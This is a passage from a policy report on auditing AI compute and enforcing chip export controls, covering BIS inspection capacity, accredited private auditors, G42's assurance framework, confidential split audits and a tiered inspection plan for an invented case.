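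A verifier needs the supplier, because only the supplier can certify a key in the factory. But an outside party can handle most of the later steps. It can send the nonces, keep the signed replies, run some of the landmark servers and compare the results with the register. The supplier then provides keys and reference values, but doesn't decide which customers pass.

### The capacity of the Bureau of Industry and Security

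Unlike a private verifier, a government body can punish false statements. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which already visits foreign buyers of controlled goods. It rates a visit "favorable" if the buyer complies, "unfavorable" if there are signs that it doesn't, and "unverified" if the inspectors can't complete the check, for example because they can't find the buyer.

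The bureau recorded 2,988 such checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which examined controls on Russia and Belarus. Of the 676 checks related to those two countries, 38 (6%) were rated unfavourable and 94 (14%) were unverified, so inspectors more often failed to complete a check than found signs of a violation. The bureau counted both groups when it told the auditors that nearly 20% of these checks had unfavourable outcomes, and it argued that this showed the checks were effective.

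Following up on the checks has also been a problem. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covers 642 checks on exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, when there were 9.3 million such exports. Of the 642 checks, 99 were still open. Of those 99, 23 had not been carried out, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. The bureau's managers learned this from the auditors because their software can't send reminders about overdue checks.

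In its reply to the Russia audit, the bureau objected to comparisons with total exports, since most exports are harmless or outside its jurisdiction. The objection is fair, but it doesn't explain the overdue checks. A compute audit would produce many discrepancies, so its budget has to include staff to investigate them.

The bureau has grown slowly. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the bureau's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, and that it had no long-term workforce plan. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* gives the bureau's 2026 budget as $235 million and its 2027 request as $450 million, with 1,077 positions. A draft Senate Appropriations Committee bill (2026), dated 12 November, would provide $414.2 million, the figure in the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.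 This would give the bureau about five-sixths of the increase the administration wants.

Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that the enforcement unit's resources were "spread too thin" (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Kessler asked to raise the unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its positions from 299 to 669. The number of enforcement officials abroad would rise from 25 to 65.

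### Accredited private auditors

Private firms could carry out many more inspections without the bureau having to grow much. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald describes a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy to require importers of certain goods to hire an auditor accredited by the bureau. The auditor would visit data centres at random, compare the number of servers with the number expected, examine a few closely and report suspected violations. Accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, manufacturers and new specialised firms could apply for accreditation. The bureau would approve each auditor's plan and could penalise an auditor that didn't follow it.

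The bureau could make an audit a condition of an export licence, or waive the licence for buyers that use an accredited auditor. Either way, a buyer that refused access would risk losing the hardware. This would give an auditor considerable power over a foreign operator but none over a US data centre that bought its machines at home, for which the United States would need a different law.

Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million accelerators would give a 95% chance of detecting a random accelerator's diversion within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the accelerators' purchase price, at about $3,000 each. The bureau now makes about 1,500 checks a year on all controlled goods, and one officer covers Southeast Asia and Australasia. At the proposed rate, its 1,500 checks would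 cover about 1.8 million accelerators if it inspected nothing else.

The 95% figure appears to assume that a visit reveals any diversion at the site. That assumption is reasonable if whole racks are missing, but 300 random checks at operator A would find a single missing accelerator only 1.5% of the time. The scheme is probably much better at catching smugglers who divert whole shipments than at catching an employee who takes one unit.

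The bureau would need three people for two to five months to start the programme, and 6 to 14 people to run it. Grunewald calls these numbers highly uncertain, but even 14 would be less than 5% of the enforcement unit's current positions.

The arrangement's main weakness is that the importer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor with a reputation for finding problems may lose clients to a more lenient one. The bureau could reduce this risk by assigning the auditors itself, setting fees that don't depend on what they find, and secretly repeating some of their inspections. Repeating one in twenty would take 42 visits a year per million accelerators. Since manufacturers could also apply to be auditors, the bureau would need a rule against auditing one's own products.

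Requiring a set number of visits can also encourage superficial ones. The Commerce Department's inspector general asked the bureau to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. The bureau refused, arguing that an arbitrary target would push staff to meet the number rather than review thoroughly. The inspector general replied that the bureau already sets annual targets. A private auditor with a quota would also be tempted to make superficial visits, and secretly repeating its inspections would help with this too.

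Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* proposes a broader version of the idea for AI. Governments would set the policy goals, license private regulators, and require AI companies to buy the regulators' services.

### G42's assurance framework

An operator may also build its own system to reassure the government that controls its supply. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has approval to buy advanced Nvidia chips. On 23 February 2026 it released details of a planned assurance framework for these chips (The National, 2026).

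The framework should give continuous information about where US accelerators are, who controls them and what they are authorised to do. G42 also plans to track compute use cryptographically, at the level of tokens, and to set up channels to regulators. It hopes other members of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on the AI supply chain, will copy the approach.

The accelerators would run inside G42's Regulated Technology Environment, which restricts access, screens staff and logs activity. According to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a company press release, G42 pioneered this environment and has approval for it under the bureau's guidelines. G42 also has an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement with Microsoft, part of a $1.5 billion partnership the companies announced in April 2024. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls the agreement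 the first of its kind.

Records like these would make an auditor's work much easier. If token-level tracking means counting the tokens each model processes, it could also support a compute estimate. But the framework is still a plan, G42 would be reporting on itself, and its announcement names no outside auditor. A regulator should at least be able to send its own nonces, compare the serial numbers with the designer's sales records, and have somebody count the machines.

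### Sending results instead of secrets

Operators want to hide their customers, prices and spare capacity, and they have to protect the layout and security of their buildings. Developers want to hide their models, code, training data, and the size and timing of their training runs. Suppliers want to hide their firmware's source code and their chip designs. Much of this is secret because the firms compete, so they may object less to a regulator than to an auditor who also works for a rival.

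No single auditor needs to see all of it. In the invented case, one team could audit the three operators, another could audit the developer, and the regulator would receive only their results.

| Question | What stays with its owner | Who examines it | What the regulator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the registered accelerators there? | Floor plans, other customers' machines | Operators' auditor | Number checked, list of mismatches |
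| Is the firmware sound? | Source code, chip designs | Laboratory that the supplier and regulator both accept | Hashes of approved versions |
| How many hours did the developer use? | Other customers' names and prices | Operators' auditor | Total accelerator-hours for the developer |
| How much compute did its training need? | Model size, data, training logs | Developer's auditor | FLOP, with an error range |
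| Did the declared work take place? | Model, code and data | Equipment in a sealed room | Match or mismatch for each sample |

Suppose that operator B reports 25% utilisation, as in the earlier example. The operators' auditor calculates a total of 9.95 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and the developer's auditor 1.12 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so only the second is above California's threshold. The regulator asks both auditors for a figure per operator and finds that the difference comes from B. Nobody has to open B's daily logs until this point. The regulator still doesn't know how large the model is, because the compute total gives only the product of model size and training data.

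If the regulator sees only an auditor's result, it can't spot the auditor's mistakes. Each firm should therefore keep the underlying records and give the regulator a hash of them at the start. If there is a dispute, a second auditor can repeat the work on the original files.

Hardware may eventually do some of this automatically. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) explains how an operator could prove to a third party which code ran on a device without exposing confidential data. The obstacles include suppliers the verifier doesn't trust and hardware flaws that nobody can patch after manufacture.

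### Terms for subcontractors and resellers

Operator C's contract is with the reseller, so an auditor whom the developer hires has no automatic right to see C's logs. Landlords, repair firms and recyclers may hold evidence as well. The law firm Katten's advice on the new US export rule, to include rights to audit, suspend and terminate, is a good start. For a compute audit, every firm in the chain should accept the following terms and impose them on its own subcontractors:

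- It keeps allocation logs, serial numbers and repair tickets until the audit is over.
- It tells the verifier who uses the capacity, but need not tell the other firms.
- It admits the verifier to the site and relays attestation requests unaltered, within a fixed time.
- It doesn't sublet capacity, move accelerators or swap parts without updating the register.
- The verifier may use what it learns only for the audit, and may not advise a competitor for an agreed period.
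- Hours that a firm refuses to document count as unverified, and repeated refusal ends the contract.

The last term gives the developer a reason to choose cooperative partners. If the reseller withheld C's records, 4.32 million of the developer's 64.8 million accelerator-hours would count as unverified. The developer would have to explain that gap to the regulator and probably look for a different reseller next time.

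### A joint team for an international agreement

Rival states are unlikely to accept an auditor that only one of them accredits. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assesses which AI agreements such states could verify by other means. It deliberately makes difficult assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss and that the rules must also cover military and intelligence uses.

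| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Pooling is easy to verify because members of a shared institution normally see enough of its work to know that nobody is misusing the resources. Rules on computation are harder to verify because one state can't reliably observe what another state's machines are doing. One scheme for verifying such rules would need single-purpose verification devices in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked and can use to run tests on confidential data. The sealed room in Cankaya's design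 is a small version of the same idea.

Harack and colleagues think such a system is possible within a few years if states make a serious effort. That may be optimistic, since many of the necessary devices are still designs or small prototypes. But a joint team could start counting accelerators and comparing serial numbers before those devices are ready. Its findings would also be easier to share than an intelligence agency's, which Ruiloba Portilla notes are harder for third parties to verify.

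### A tiered plan for the invented case

The invented case involves ordinary companies, so a regulator could use accredited private auditors. The regulator should choose the auditors itself and keep its power to demand records. The three operators have about 33,000 accelerators, including A's stored units and all of C's pool. The audit would have four tiers.

1. **Records for every unit.** The operators' auditor compares the register with sales, deliveries, repairs and leases, and accounts for every accelerator-hour. The developer's auditor estimates the compute from the model and its training data.
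2. **Attestation wherever the hardware supports it.** The auditor sends a new nonce to every accelerator that is switched on, and to the processors, network cards and management controllers that can reply. Units in storage and parts that can't attest go on a list for physical checks.
3. **Physical samples.** An inspector checks about 300 random units at each operator, plus some from that list.
4. **Intrusive tests.** The auditor opens servers, installs meters or re-runs work only if an earlier tier has produced a discrepancy that it can state in writing.

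The inspector has to draw a separate sample at each operator because the required sample size barely depends on the size of the site. For a 95% chance of finding a 1% shortfall, the inspector needs 297 checks at operator A, 294 at B and 291 at C. If the inspector instead drew 300 units from all 33,000, only about 45 would be at C, and the chance of finding a 1% shortfall there would be about 36%.

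The examples in earlier sections show how the fourth tier could start.

| Stated discrepancy | First response | Intrusive test if it remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The builder shipped 128 of A's accelerators to an undeclared address | Ask the builder and A for the order and delivery papers | Visit the address and attest the units |
| C's records lack 108,000 accelerator-hours | Sort the records by serial number | Open the affected servers and compare activity logs |
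| B reports 25% utilisation, but the developer's tokens imply 35% | Check which peak speed B used | Meter B's power and re-run samples of the training |
| Some servers still fail attestation after the repair deadline | Ask for the update and repair records | Open the servers and compare parts with the as-built record |

At the rates in the accreditation proposal, 33,000 accelerators would need about 28 inspections a year, costing about $83,000 in total. The real cost would probably be higher, because a small programme would spread its fixed costs over fewer visits and because the proposed inspections examine only a few servers closely. The estimate also excludes the records and the attestation. But the proposal's figures imply a price of $50,000 per accelerator, or about $1.7 billion for all of them, so even ten times the estimated annual cost would be 0.05% of the purchase price.

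Intrusive tests cost much more. Cankaya's ideal limit is 1% of the hardware's cost, which here would allow up to about $17 million for a complete low-trust system. That figure is a target, since nobody has finished building such a system, but it is a good reason to save intrusive tests for discrepancies that cheaper checks can't explain.

### Objections from operators and suppliers

Chip companies have called location tracking burdensome, and they could say the same about audits. For inspections, the estimates above are fairly strong evidence against this, but they may leave out the operator's staff time and the cost of interrupting a training run to open a server. Attestation interrupts training much less, so using it first should keep this cost down.

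**Security.** Giving an outside verifier an account on the operator's systems creates another way in for attackers, and a register of sites and serial numbers would be valuable to thieves and foreign spies. If the operator relays the verifier's requests, the verifier needs no account, but the register is still a risk. Whoever keeps the register can store site addresses apart from serial numbers and limit who can combine them, but inspectors need both.

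**Confidentiality.** Splitting the audit between teams limits what each team learns, and the contract can forbid other uses of the information. This may not fully satisfy a developer whose operators are also its competitors. Few firms will have engineers who understand several accelerator designs, so the same auditor may well work for two rivals. The regulator could require the firm to use separate teams for them, or do the most sensitive work itself.

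Microsoft and Nvidia lobbied against earlier US export rules, arguing that they would drive allies to Chinese suppliers, The National reports. Suppliers could make the same argument about audits. But Ruiloba Portilla expects verification to attract foreign customers, because they could check that a US cloud company keeps their data confidential. That should reassure customers who distrust the operator, but not those who distrust the US government and would see the auditor as working for it.
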